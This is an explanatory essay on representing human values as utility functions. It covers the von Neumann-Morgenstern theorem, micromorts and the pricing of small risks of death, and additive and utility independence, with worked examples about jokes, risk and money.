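# Can human values be written as utility functions over simple quantities?

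## What it means to write values as a utility function

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, chosen so that between any two gambles a person prefers the one with the higher average number. Decision theorists use utility functions to measure how strongly someone wants one thing compared with another. Frank Ramsey proposed the basic method in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built a theorem on it in 1944. In everyday talk, people use the phrase more loosely for almost any weighted list of things they care about.

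One such list belongs to a woman who wants fewer micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) and wants to tell her friends more jokes. She gives each micromort a weight of minus 1 and each joke a weight of plus 3. Both are simple quantities, meaning that each is one measurable feature of an outcome or an option. What would have to be true of her for this list to be a utility function?

The two entries are different kinds of thing. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and an outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, in as much detail as she cares about. The number of jokes she tells is part of an outcome, but a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is a feature of the option she chose that morning. By the end of the day she is either alive or dead. Her weights imply that she would accept two micromorts, but not four, to tell one more joke. Whether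 that is true of her depends on her preferences over gambles.

### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose someone can only rank outcomes from worst to best. Any numbers that rise in the same order will represent her ranking, and decision theorists call these ordinal utilities. They can't be used to compare gambles, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Replacing the 5 with a 10 leaves her ranking unchanged, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second gamble looks better.

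Ramsey's remedy, which von Neumann and Morgenstern took up, was to ask about gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, and we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) = 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4. Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If she were indifferent at a chance of 1/10 instead, Bangkok would be only a small improvement on Amsterdam.

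This procedure assumes that she judges a lottery by its average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what her preferences have to be like for the assumption to hold. They need to satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A.
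- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if B is at least as good as A, then putting B in A's place inside a larger lottery, and leaving the rest alone, never makes that lottery worse.

The theorem is that her preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. (Expected utility is the average from before: multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up.)

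The core of the proof assigns utility 1 to her best outcome and 0 to her worst. By Continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and the proof defines its utility as the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in any gamble with its matching lottery. The result is a single lottery between the best and the worst, and its chance of the best outcome equals the expected utility of the original gamble. She prefers lotteries with a larger chance of the best outcome, so she prefers gambles with higher expected utility.

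All four axioms have critics. Completeness would require everyone to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and that requirement is doubtful. Transitivity has a well-known defence, the money pump. Someone who will trade A for B and B for C, but who strictly prefers A to C, will pay a small sum to get from C back to A. She then holds what she started with but has less money. Independence has famous counterexamples, in which ordinary people violate it without seeming irrational.

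Continuity is the axiom that matters most for the woman's list, because it implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for a modest gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reply to the many people who feel that no chance of death is worth $10. They would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, and crossing a street carries a small chance of death.

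The theorem also assumes that probabilities are known from the start, which is more reasonable for a micromort than for the chance that a joke falls flat. Leonard Savage proved a related theorem in 1954 that derives a person's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences. In the comments on the blog post *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one person objected that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem can't explain why anyone would reason with probabilities, because it assumes them. Another replied that one source of agreed chances, such as a fair coin, is enough to work out a person's other probabilities. Suppose a person prefers A to B, and is indifferent between "A if it rains, otherwise B" and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. Then she treats rain as 60% likely. The reply doesn't really answer the objection, but it does deal with the practical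 problem of measuring someone's utilities when nobody has stated the odds, which is what matters for writing down her values.

### What the numbers mean

The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. Multiplying all the numbers by the same positive constant and then adding the same constant to each always represents the same preferences.

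So a utility taken alone carries no information, and neither does a ratio of two utilities. Cardiff's number is 4/3 of Bangkok's on the first scale and 5/4 of it on the second. But look at how far Bangkok is above Amsterdam, as a share of how far Cardiff is above Amsterdam:

- first scale: (3/4 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 3/4
- second scale: (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 3/4

Subtracting one utility from another removes the added constant, and dividing one difference by another removes the multiplier. Only ratios of utility differences stay the same when the scale changes, so only they can describe the person.

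The blog post *Pinpointing Utility* shows how to do this with an example. It sets the value of a normal day at zero and uses the improvement from one tasty sandwich as the unit. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain sandwich and a 1/500 chance of spending tomorrow as a whale. The whale-day is then 500 sandwiches better than a normal day. Suppose he is also indifferent between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of the usual rain. A certain sunny day is then worth the same to him as a 1/150 chance of the whale-day, since 1/500 divided by 0.3 is 1/150. His first two answers imply this third preference even though nobody asked him about it, so if he rejects it, he has to revise at least one of them.

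This does not mean he would trade his day as a whale for 500 sandwiches. The unit was the difference that one sandwich makes to an otherwise normal day, and a fifth sandwich may make no difference. Similarly, "plus 3 for each joke" might be right for the first joke of the evening but badly wrong for the fortieth.

Two people also can't compare their numbers without a further assumption. Two travellers could agree on every lottery over the three cities even if one would love Cardiff and the other would only dislike it less than the alternatives. If the woman cares how much her friends enjoy her jokes, she has to include their enjoyment in the outcomes she ranks, because she can't simply add their utilities to hers.

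### A utility function that fits any behaviour

On a loose enough reading, everything that acts has a utility function. Suppose the function assigns 1 to whatever act a person performs at each moment and 0 to every other act open to them. That person then maximises utility at every moment of their life. The same method works for a thermostat, or for a man who spends the afternoon trading in a circle and paying for each trade. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* cites as a standard point that seemingly anything fits a trivial model of a utility maximiser.

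The construction has some use because it puts all agents into the same format, which lets theorists state results about all of them at once. But it gives no information about what someone values. An observer can fill in the numbers only after seeing what the person does, so the numbers can't predict her next choice or help her make it. In the sandwich and whale example, by contrast, two answers were enough to work out a third.

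The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms constrain a person's choices only if the list of outcomes is fixed before she chooses. One set of utilities then has to fit all her choices among gambles on that list. If an observer may redescribe the outcomes after every choice, no choice can violate an axiom.

Some redescribing is reasonable, so it is hard to say how much is too much. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by looks. She may well prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates Transitivity. The philosopher John Broome would reply that if the comparison changes how she sees a car, the description of the option should include that comparison, which removes the cycle. But if we keep redescribing options this way, every choice ends up with its own outcome, and we are back to the 1-and-0 function.

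One commenter on the same post went looking for a condition that would exclude the trivial cases, and found a problem with each candidate:

- The function must have low complexity. But human values are complex.
- It must concern only states of the world. But people care about whole histories, and would prevent past suffering if they could.
- It must be comprehensible to a human. But a function drawn from an octopus's values might be thoroughly alien.

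Requiring the function to run over simple quantities is another condition of this type. It excludes the 1-and-0 function, because nobody can count "doing what she will do" before she has done it, but it may also exclude the values of many actual people.

### Three questions that people run together

Someone who claims that human values are a utility function, or denies it, may be answering any of three questions.

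Once the outcomes are settled in advance, whether a person has a utility function depends on whether her preferences satisfy the axioms. Experiments on choice suggest that most people's don't, at least not strictly. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes two weaker claims. The first is that a utility function is often a useful model of human preferences. The second is that a person's values would converge on one if she had enough time and resources to reflect. An economist's rough model of shoppers could support the first claim without bearing on the second. Someone whose choices are inconsistent today might still settle on consistent ones after long thought.

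*Does the function factor into simple quantities?* To factor a utility function is to write it as a combination of separate functions, each of one simple quantity. In the easiest case the combination is additive, a plain sum with no interaction between the quantities:

U = f(jokes told) + g(hours of company) + h(years lived) + …

The theorem doesn't help here, because it assigns a number to each whole outcome and none to the parts. *Pinpointing Utility* describes someone who likes sandwiches and likes sunshine but finds the two together horrifying, perhaps because an adult drilled into him as a child that bread in the sun was bad. He can satisfy all four axioms, but no sum of a sandwich term and a sunshine term will describe his preferences. For such a sum to exist, his preferences would have to meet conditions beyond the four axioms.

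Whether a utility function has a short formula is a separate question from whether it is a sum of separate terms. A person's utility might be the sum of ten thousand terms, each with its own curve, and be too long to fit on a page. A short formula also need not be a sum. If a joke counts once for every friend who hears it, the utility of an evening is the number of jokes times the number of listeners.

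Opinions differ on how long such a function would have to be. *Fake Utility Functions* flatly warns against expecting human morality to compress to a simple utility function. *Distinctions when Discussing Utility Functions* is more hopeful and gives a toy function with three terms: 5 for each unit of one's own happiness, 3 for each unit of a family member's, and 1 for each unit of interestingness in the universe. The post calls this function incredibly simple and uses it to illustrate the format, so it is not evidence that anyone's values can be written that briefly.

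### Ends, means and vocabulary

The toy function comes with a second list, which assigns 5 to gaining a dollar, −30 to an average headache, and 10 to seeing a family member smile. These numbers are estimates of how much each thing affects what the person ultimately cares about. The second list could go on forever because countless things might affect someone's happiness, while the first can be short because it includes only what the person ultimately cares about.

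A terminal value, which philosophers also call a "final value", is something a person values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person values because of what it leads to. *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, uses chocolate and cars as examples. People who enjoy chocolate don't want it for its further consequences, whereas people mostly get into a car to get somewhere else.

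Arbital also warns that a total of instrumental values may count the same value more than once. The woman's list is open to this error. Suppose she dreads death only because it would end the jokes, and she expects to tell another 10,000 of them if she survives. One micromort then reduces the number she can expect to tell by 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 jokes. If she adds up the jokes she expects to tell, with the risk of death already in the calculation, and then subtracts a penalty for each micromort, she counts the same loss twice. If she also wants to be alive for its own sake, a separate term for survival is correct, and its size depends on how much of her aversion to death remains after she has counted the jokes.

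So she needs to know which of her wants are terminal before she can write the sum. Anyone who writes down a utility function uses some specification language, meaning a set of variables and operations. If the language has "jokes told to friends" as a variable, she can enter jokes as a terminal value. If it has only "laughter" and "affection", she may be able to express the same preferences, but with jokes as a means. This leaves open whether calling the jokes terminal describes a fact about her or follows from the vocabulary.

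## Micromorts: putting a price on small risks of death

The micromort on the woman's list comes from decision analysis, the practice of making hard decisions by writing down the options, the probabilities and the decision maker's preferences. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found the field, defined the unit in a 1980 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He wanted people to make consistent decisions about risks to their own lives. He argued that for everyday safety decisions a person needs only one number, the price at which he will buy or sell a small chance of death.

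Running a marathon carries about 7 micromorts, according to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*. A general anaesthetic carries about 10, not counting the risk of the operation itself, according to the mathematics magazine Plus (2010). Howard (1989), in *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, put an American's risk from motor vehicles at about 270 micromorts a year. The same figure appears in his 1980 table of accidents from 1966, so it is probably out of date. These are all averages, and a runner with a weak heart faces more than 7 micromorts from a marathon.

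Governments quote the same kind of price in a larger unit, the value of a statistical life. *Valuation of Health Risks* explains it with a screening programme that lowers everyone's yearly risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. If people would pay $100 each on average, 10,000 of them would together pay $1 million to prevent one death among them, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million. Each person is paying $100 to remove 100 micromorts, or $1 per micromort, rather than buying a life.

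The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, version in force since March 2026) gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, or $14.20 per micromort. A guard rail that reduces the risk to each of 100,000 drivers by 50 micromorts would prevent five deaths on average, so the department would count its benefit as $71 million.

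### Why the price rises faster than the risk

Leave the jokes aside for a moment, and suppose that the woman cares only about whether she is alive and how much money she has. Write her wealth as w, in millions of dollars, and let her utility function be

u(alive, w) = 1 − 0.1/w
u(dead) = 0

She has $1 million, so her utility is 0.9. If she lives, more money always helps, but her utility never quite reaches 1. If she dies, money is no use to her.

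At a fixed level of wealth, her expected utility under a risk p of death is (1 − p) · 0.9. This is linear in p, so every micromort lowers her expected utility by 0.0000009, whether it is her first or her fifty-thousandth.

The money price behaves differently. Howard's thought experiment was a black pill that kills painlessly with probability p and comes with a payment. If the payment is x million dollars, the woman is indifferent when

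(1 − p) · (1 − 0.1/(1 + x)) = 0.9

which gives x = 0.9p / (0.1 − p). We can also ask the opposite question: how much would she pay to remove a risk she already faces? The same method gives 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

| Risk of death | Least she would accept to take it | Linear price ($9 per micromort) | Most she would pay to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $9 | $9 | $9 |
| 0.1% | $9,091 | $9,000 | $8,920 |
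| 1% | $100,000 | $90,000 | $83,000 |
| 5% | $900,000 | $450,000 | $310,000 |
| 10% | no sum is enough | $900,000 | $474,000 |

Her asking price per micromort rises because each further dollar does less for her, while each further micromort does as much harm as the last. Once she has accepted a 5% risk, she would charge $36 for the next micromort. At a 10% risk, even unlimited wealth would only bring her expected utility back to 0.9 · 1 = 0.9, where she started. This 10% limit is (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0), a ratio of utility differences, so it doesn't depend on the scale used for utility.

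Howard found the same pattern with a more realistic model. In his example, a 25-year-old man has $20,000 a year to spend beyond bare survival and can expect to live another 46.2 years. He would buy or sell micromorts at $2.43 each. He would not accept a risk of death above 10.3% for any payment, yet he could pay at most $363,000 to escape certain death, because that is all he can raise. It is consistent to refuse every offer for your life while having a limited amount to spend on saving it.

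The constant price works for the man in Howard's example up to about 1,000 micromorts. Howard called the mistake of extending it further the "incremental fallacy", the belief that if someone takes small risks for money, there must be a sum for which he should agree to be killed. This is also why he preferred to say $2.43 per micromort rather than $2.43 million per life. In the second of his papers in Howard and Matheson, he admits that the change is cosmetic but implies that cosmetic changes can matter.

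The woman commits this fallacy if she applies her list without a limit. It scores a micromort at minus 1 and a joke at plus 3, which would imply that she should accept certain death in exchange for 333,334 jokes.

The judge Richard Posner conjectured that as risks become minuscule, people's willingness to pay to avoid them falls faster than the risks do. He therefore valued a life at only $50,000 when discussing the chance that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that a life's value doesn't change with the probability of losing it, and restores the figure to $5 million. The worked example supports this objection for small risks, since the woman's price is $9 per micromort whether she faces one micromort or a hundredth of one. But the objection fails as a general principle about money, because her price per micromort is twice as high at a 5%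 risk. The utility gap of 0.9 between living and dying at her present wealth stays constant.

Her price also depends heavily on her wealth. With $500,000 the same utility function gives $2 per micromort, and with $2 million it gives $38. The utility she gets from being alive rises only from 0.8 to 0.95 between those two levels of wealth, so most of the nineteenfold difference in price arises because each dollar matters less to her when she is richer. A low price for a micromort is therefore poor evidence that someone cares little about staying alive. *The Benefits and Costs of Social Distancing in Rich and Poor Countries* (2020) similarly notes that poor workers may accept dangerous jobs for little extra pay out of necessity.

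The same paper questions whether economists should apply these values to a pandemic, because they estimate them from risks of around 1 in 10,000. In Bangladesh, moving from no mitigation to social distancing lowered the average person's estimated risk by about 1 in 1,000. In the worked example, a linear price is only about 1% off for a risk of that size. The error could be large for old people, whose risk may change by several percentage points. A linear price would underestimate the compensation they would need to accept the risk and overestimate what they would pay to remove it.

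### Wages and surveys

Economists rarely know anyone's utility function, so they estimate the price of a micromort from what people do or say. One method compares wages. If two jobs differ only in that one carries 100 more micromorts and pays $630 more a year, people who take the riskier job are accepting $6.30 per micromort.

Real jobs differ in many ways besides risk. Workers who could earn well anywhere may also give up some pay for a safer job, which makes dangerous jobs look badly paid. Dupuy and Galichon (2023), in *A Note on the Estimation of Job Amenities and Labor Productivity*, fit one model to both who works in which job and what the jobs pay. From US data for 2017, they estimate a value of $6.3 million per statistical life. Estimates based on wages have varied widely over the years. Graham and Vaupel (1981) cite nine studies with values from $300,000 to $3.5 million. The method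 also assumes that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are.

The alternative is to ask people directly. ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, reports on a Czech survey run in 2014 and repeated in 2019, which asked people aged 45 to 60 yes-or-no questions about paying to reduce their risk of dying from cancer. The 2019 answers imply a value of €4.22 million, about 1.4 times the 2014 figure, while real income per head grew by 19%. That is decent agreement by the standards of this field, although the researchers kept only 753 of 1,145 questionnaires in the first round and 926 of 1,253 in the second.

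A more demanding check is whether people pay more to remove a bigger risk. For small risks, expected utility requires the payment to be almost proportional to the risk, as the first two rows of the table show. People's stated payments often rise much less than that. *Chained Approach vs Contingent Valuation for Estimating the Value of Risk Reduction*, which surveyed 500 Swedish adults, starts from the finding that the estimated value of a statistical life varies with the size of the risk reduction in the question. The insensitivity remained when economists tried such questions with real payments.

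Suppose someone would pay $100 to remove 10 micromorts and $130 to remove 100, which is $10 per micromort in the first case and $1.30 in the second. No utilities for life, death and money fit both answers. An agency could calculate his value of a statistical life as either $10 million or $1.3 million, depending on which question it chose to ask. His answers also go against Posner's conjecture, because he would pay more per micromort when the risk is smaller.

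Some people do better. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) used micromorts to measure the preferences of an expert, who said what he would pay to avoid chances of death ranging from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. His answers stayed within a factor of two of a straight line, with a median of $20 per micromort. But he was only one person, and he was used to thinking about probabilities. A factor of two is also a generous margin, since the woman in the worked example would stay within it at a 5% risk, where her willingness to pay has clearly departed from a straight line. Still, his answers suggest that the trouble may come partly from most people's unfamiliarity with very small numbers, and only partly from what they want.

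The OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL* describes a database of more than 4,000 VSL estimates from studies published between 1973 and 2023. Averaging these estimates reduces random error, but if most respondents barely react to the size of the risk, the average will still depend on which risk sizes researchers chose to ask about.

### Can someone value a micromort for its own sake?

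A micromort is a property of an option, not an outcome, so p does not appear in the worked example's utility function. It appears only in the expected utility of an option, (1 − p) · 0.9.

Economists often include the probability of death in the expression that a consumer maximises, which makes it easy to mistake for something the consumer values for its own sake. Linnerooth, in *The Value of Human Life*, reviews four models in which the consumer knows and controls the probability of premature death. But a consumer can control that probability only as a means to other things, just as a driver turns a steering wheel to get somewhere.

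Howard's utility function has no term for risk either. It has two inputs, yearly consumption c and remaining years of life ℓ, which he first combines into a single quantity. For the 25-year-old man it is

c · (ℓ / ℓ̄)²

where ℓ̄ is the number of years he can expect to live. (This is a product and not a sum, so the worth of extra consumption depends on how long he lives, a kind of interaction that the next section takes up.) Howard then applies a curve that reflects how willing the man is to gamble. The price of $2.43 per micromort is a result of the calculation. It also depends on what the man can do with the money. Howard has him turn any payment into a steady income for life, whereas *A Prescriptive Model for Health Safety and Consumption Decisions* (2022) lets the decision maker borrow and lend as expectations about income and health change.

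So the minus 1 on the woman's list is an instrumental value. It summarises how bad a small chance of death is for her, given how much she wants to live and what else she wants.

People may also dislike being exposed to danger, even when no harm results. Many would choose to save 50 lives for certain over an even chance of saving 100 or none, and can explain the choice only by saying that they would rather not gamble. But the choice also fits an ordinary utility function in which the second fifty lives add less than the first fifty, so it is weaker evidence of a dislike of risk than it seems. Similarly, the woman with $1 million refuses a 10% risk at any price, although her utility function includes no dislike of risk as such.

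But a person who insists that every life counts the same can't give that explanation. If he still prefers the certain 50, where does his dislike of risk belong?

It might be fear. If the woman lies awake before an operation, those hours are part of the outcome for her, so they can enter her utility function as a simple quantity. But fear depends on what she believes, not on the actual number of micromorts. We could ask what she would pay now to cancel a 10-micromort exposure that she will forget as soon as she answers. If she would pay only what avoiding the chance of death is worth to her, then it is fear that she dislikes.

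Suppose she would pay extra even then, because she wants the history of her life to contain as little danger as possible. An outcome can include any detail she cares about, so "alive, having run a 10-micromort risk" can be an outcome, and a count of micromorts can be a terminal value after all. But the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires her to have preferences over all gambles on her outcomes, including a guarantee of "alive, having just run a 10% risk of death". Nobody can offer her that, since a guarantee of survival removes the risk. Much of her utility function would then depend on preferences between impossible options. The same freedom to redescribe outcomes also allows the function that assigns 1 to whatever a person does.

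Alternatively, her dislike of risk may come from how she treats probabilities. Suppose she squares her chance of survival before multiplying it by her utility, and so ranks options by (1 − p)² · u. Small risks now count double, and she charges $18 for a micromort instead of $9. But taking the square root of every score leaves her ranking unchanged and gives (1 − p) · √u, which is the expected utility of someone who treats probabilities normally but has a different utility function for being alive. If each gamble offers only death or one particular level of wealth, her choices can't show whether she dislikes risk or just cares less about extra money compared with staying alive. Her choices among gambles with several possible levels of wealth could distinguish the two explanations.

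An old puzzle about Russian roulette reveals a preference that this trick can't account for. Suppose someone forces the woman to play with a six-chamber revolver but offers to remove one bullet for a price. According to her utility function, she should pay up to $750,000 if the gun holds four bullets, but only up to $600,000 if it holds one. She should pay more in the first case because she will probably die anyway, which makes her money less useful to her. But the common intuition is that removing the only bullet is worth more, because it makes her safe.

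To fit that intuition, we could add a bonus for eliminating one named danger. A bonus for certainty would not apply, because even when the gun is empty she still faces traffic, falls and infections. The survey answers fit the same idea. The man who would pay $100 to remove 10 micromorts and $130 to remove 100 behaves as if he paid about $97 to eliminate a danger, plus about 33 cents for each micromort.

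If that is his rule, we can nearly double what he will pay by describing one 10-micromort hazard as two hazards of 5. It is hard to believe he values the rule for its own sake, because what he pays depends on how someone else divides up the hazards. He might well drop the rule once he noticed this. A dislike of fear would remain, and so might a wish for a life with little danger.

### What a count of micromorts leaves out

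Measuring risk in micromorts treats all deaths as the same outcome, though few people see them that way. For Howard's 25-year-old, a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of losing 46.2 years, or an average loss of about 24 minutes of life. For someone with ten years left, the average loss is about 5 minutes. In Howard's model, the price of a micromort falls from about $2.67 at age fifteen to about $2.16 at thirty-five.

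Public agencies have mostly avoided such adjustments. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission published guidance under which its analysts would test their results with a value for children twice as high as for adults. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its notice (Federal Register, 2026), the Commission objected that the evidence came from only four survey studies, and that the value assigned to a person would halve on their eighteenth birthday. It also cited the outcry in 2003, when the Environmental Protection Agency used a lower value for people over 65. Some of the Commission's reasons were legal and political, such as the risk of losing in court, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether parents value a child's safety more than their own. A single value for everyone is easier to defend in public, but it ignores how many years of life are at stake, which many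 people care about.

The manner of death may matter too. Dying of cancer usually involves a long illness, and a person can reasonably count that as worse than a sudden death. *All Cancers Are Not Created Equal* lists three studies that found people will pay substantially more to avoid dying of cancer and three that found no significant difference.

Dangerous activities also injure people without killing them. In his 1984 paper, Howard adds disability to the model by asking what share of a person's remaining years, lived in full health, would be as good as all of them lived with the disability. He then prices an activity with 50 chances in a million of death, 250 of an injury such as losing a leg, and 700 of one such as losing a finger. His 25-year-old would want $606 to take part. Only about $122 of that is for the risk of death and $424 is for the risk of an injury such as losing a leg,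 so counting only the activity's 50 micromorts would leave out most of the harm.

The count is also the same whether or not the person chose the risk, though the choice mattered a great deal to Howard. He held that no one may impose a large risk on another person without consent. He suggested that courts could forbid an activity if it imposed on someone a risk worth more than about $10 at that person's own price. For his 25-year-old, that is about four micromorts, though the same man might accept hundreds a year in order to drive.

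In Howard's scheme, an imposed micromort costs the man $2.43, the same as a chosen one, and the difference is who has the right to decide. An alternative would be to make "killed by a risk that someone else imposed" a separate outcome with a lower utility than other deaths. If Howard is correct, people's anger about imposed risks is partly about rights, and raising the price of a micromort would be the wrong way to account for it.

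## Jokes told to friends: when one quantity can be valued apart from the rest

The woman's list gives 3 points to every joke, whoever hears it and whatever else happens that day. That can't be right for the fortieth joke of an evening. A joke about an old teacher is also worth more when the listeners had the same teacher, and a joke she texts to a friend is worth less to her than the same joke told at a table where everyone laughs.

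We can account for the fortieth joke by replacing "3 × jokes" with a curve f(jokes) that flattens out or turns down, and her utility function can still be a plain sum. Company is harder to account for because it interacts with the number of jokes. If a joke is worth more among friends than by text, the same number of jokes adds different amounts on different days, and no curve that depends only on the number of jokes can capture this.

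A person's values are much easier to write down if each feature of her life adds the same amount of utility whatever the other features are. Suppose she cares about ten yes-or-no features. These combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so her utility function may need 1,024 numbers, as an exercise in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out. If the function is additive, it needs only ten weights, taking a life with none of the features as zero. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2000) reports that interviewers in one medical study got through about ten outcomes an hour. At that speed, 1,024 outcomes would take more than a hundred hours. The paper also reports that inconsistent answers become much more likely after the first few questions, as people tire.

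### What independence means

Decision analysts use three conditions, each stricter than the one before:

- *Preferential independence*: a group of quantities is preferentially independent of the rest if her ranking of outcomes that differ only in that group stays the same wherever we fix the rest.
- *Utility independence*: the same, but for gambles. Her ranking of gambles in which only that group varies stays the same wherever we fix the rest.
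- *Additive independence*: her ranking of gambles depends only on the chances they give to each level of each quantity taken separately. It makes no difference to her which levels come together.

Utility independence implies preferential independence because a certain outcome is a gamble with one possible result, as Keeney (1976) explains in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*. The reverse doesn't hold. In *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973) describe a choice between $15 for certain and an even gamble between winning $100 and losing $50. Someone who will receive a colour television either way might take the gamble, since the television would console him for a loss. Without the television, he might take the $15. Money is preferentially independent of the television because he always prefers more money to less, but it is not utility independent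 because the television can change which gamble he prefers.

Winterfeldt and Fischer illustrate additive independence with two gambles. The first gives even chances of a new Porsche with $4,000 or an old Volkswagen with $1. The second gives even chances of the Porsche with $1 or the Volkswagen with $4,000. Each car and each sum of money has a probability of one half in both gambles, so additive independence requires indifference between them. Winterfeldt and Fischer expect most people to prefer the second, because it can't leave them with the old Volkswagen and only $1.

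### Choices without risk

Leave gambles aside for now, and suppose we only want a sum that ranks outcomes in the right order. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved when such a sum exists. If at least three quantities matter to a person, and her preferences are complete and transitive, a sum fits them if and only if every group of quantities is preferentially independent of the rest. (There is also a technical condition for when the possible outcomes are infinitely many.)

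Checking the quantities one at a time is not enough. Winterfeldt and Fischer show this with their own preferences about where to live. They ranked a farm and a city apartment, with a drive to work of 20 minutes or an hour, first with a fast train nearby and then without one:

| Rank | With a fast train | Without a fast train |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | farm, 20 minutes | farm, 20 minutes |
| 2 | farm, 1 hour | apartment, 20 minutes |
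| 3 | apartment, 20 minutes | farm, 1 hour |
| 4 | apartment, 1 hour | apartment, 1 hour |

Other things equal, they always preferred the farm to the apartment, the short drive to the long one, and having the train to not having it. So each quantity, taken alone, can be valued apart from the rest. But the train reverses their choice between a farm with a long drive and an apartment with a short one. A sum can't represent that reversal, because the train would add the same amount to both options.

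With ten quantities there are 1,022 groups, too many to check in practice. In 1968 another economist, W. M. Gorman, showed that far fewer checks are enough. As Keeney restates the result, if two overlapping groups are each preferentially independent of the rest, then so are their union, their overlap and the parts outside the overlap. If the woman cares about jokes, company and sleep, she needs to check only that her trade-offs between jokes and company don't depend on how much she sleeps, and that her trade-offs between company and sleep don't depend on the jokes. With ten quantities, she would need to check only nine overlapping pairs.

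If only two quantities matter to her, there are no larger groups to check, and she needs a different condition called double cancellation. Suppose she finds 5 jokes in one hour of company at least as good as 2 jokes in two hours, and 2 jokes in three hours at least as good as 8 jokes in one hour. If a sum fits her preferences, then

f(5) + g(1) ≥ f(2) + g(2)
f(2) + g(3) ≥ f(8) + g(1)

Adding these and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives f(5) + g(3) ≥ f(8) + g(2). So she must also find 5 jokes in three hours at least as good as 8 jokes in two hours. If she doesn't, no f and g will fit her preferences.

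If she satisfies the conditions, she can find the curves by matching one quantity against the other. Suppose an hour of company with five jokes is exactly as good to her as an hour and a half with none, and an hour and a half with five jokes is exactly as good as two and a quarter hours with none. The same five jokes make up for both differences in time, so g rises by as much between 1 and 1.5 hours as between 1.5 and 2.25. Winterfeldt and Fischer call a series of such steps a standard sequence. With enough steps, she can draw the whole curve without considering a gamble.

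A sum may also represent her preferences when her utility function isn't written as one. For example, if she values an evening at the number of jokes times the number of listeners, then log(jokes) + log(listeners) ranks evenings in the same order, provided there is at least one of each.

### An evening with and without jokes

When the choices are gambles, an additive utility function requires a stricter condition called additive independence. Winterfeldt and Fischer trace it to the operations researcher Peter Fishburn, who stated a version of it in 1965. If someone's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, her utility function is additive exactly when those preferences also satisfy additive independence.

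Take two yes-or-no quantities: whether the woman tells jokes to friends today, and whether she spends the evening with friends. She can have jokes without the evening by texting them. Set the utility of neither at 0 and of both at 1. She is indifferent between jokes alone and a 10% chance of both (otherwise neither), so jokes alone get 0.1. She is indifferent between an evening without jokes and a 50% chance of both, so that gets 0.5. If her utility function were a sum, having both would be worth 0.6. It is worth 1, so there is an interaction term of 0.4:

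U = 0.1J + 0.5E + 0.4JE

where J and E are 1 if she has the jokes or the evening, and 0 if she doesn't.

Suppose she can choose between two gambles. One is an even chance of both or neither, which is worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5. The other is an even chance of jokes alone or the evening alone, which is worth ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.3. Each gives her a 50% chance of jokes and a 50% chance of an evening with friends, so any weighted sum of a jokes term and an evening term has the same expected value for both gambles. She prefers the first gamble, so no additive utility function describes her preferences.

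The man choosing between gambles on cars has the opposite preference. He wants to spread his good things across the outcomes so that he gets at least one of them. *Pinpointing Utility* applies the same test to sandwiches and sunshine, and predicts indifference as long as the combination has no special value and the post's author is not already about as happy as he can get. If one treat makes a day nearly perfect, a second adds little, so the interaction is negative.

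A utility function with an interaction can still be simple. Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, introduced utility independence as a more general condition that has the additive form as a special case. Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed the idea in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. If every group of quantities is utility independent of the rest, the utility function has to be either a sum or a product of the form

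1 + kU = (1 + k · w₁ · u₁) · (1 + k · w₂ · u₂) · …

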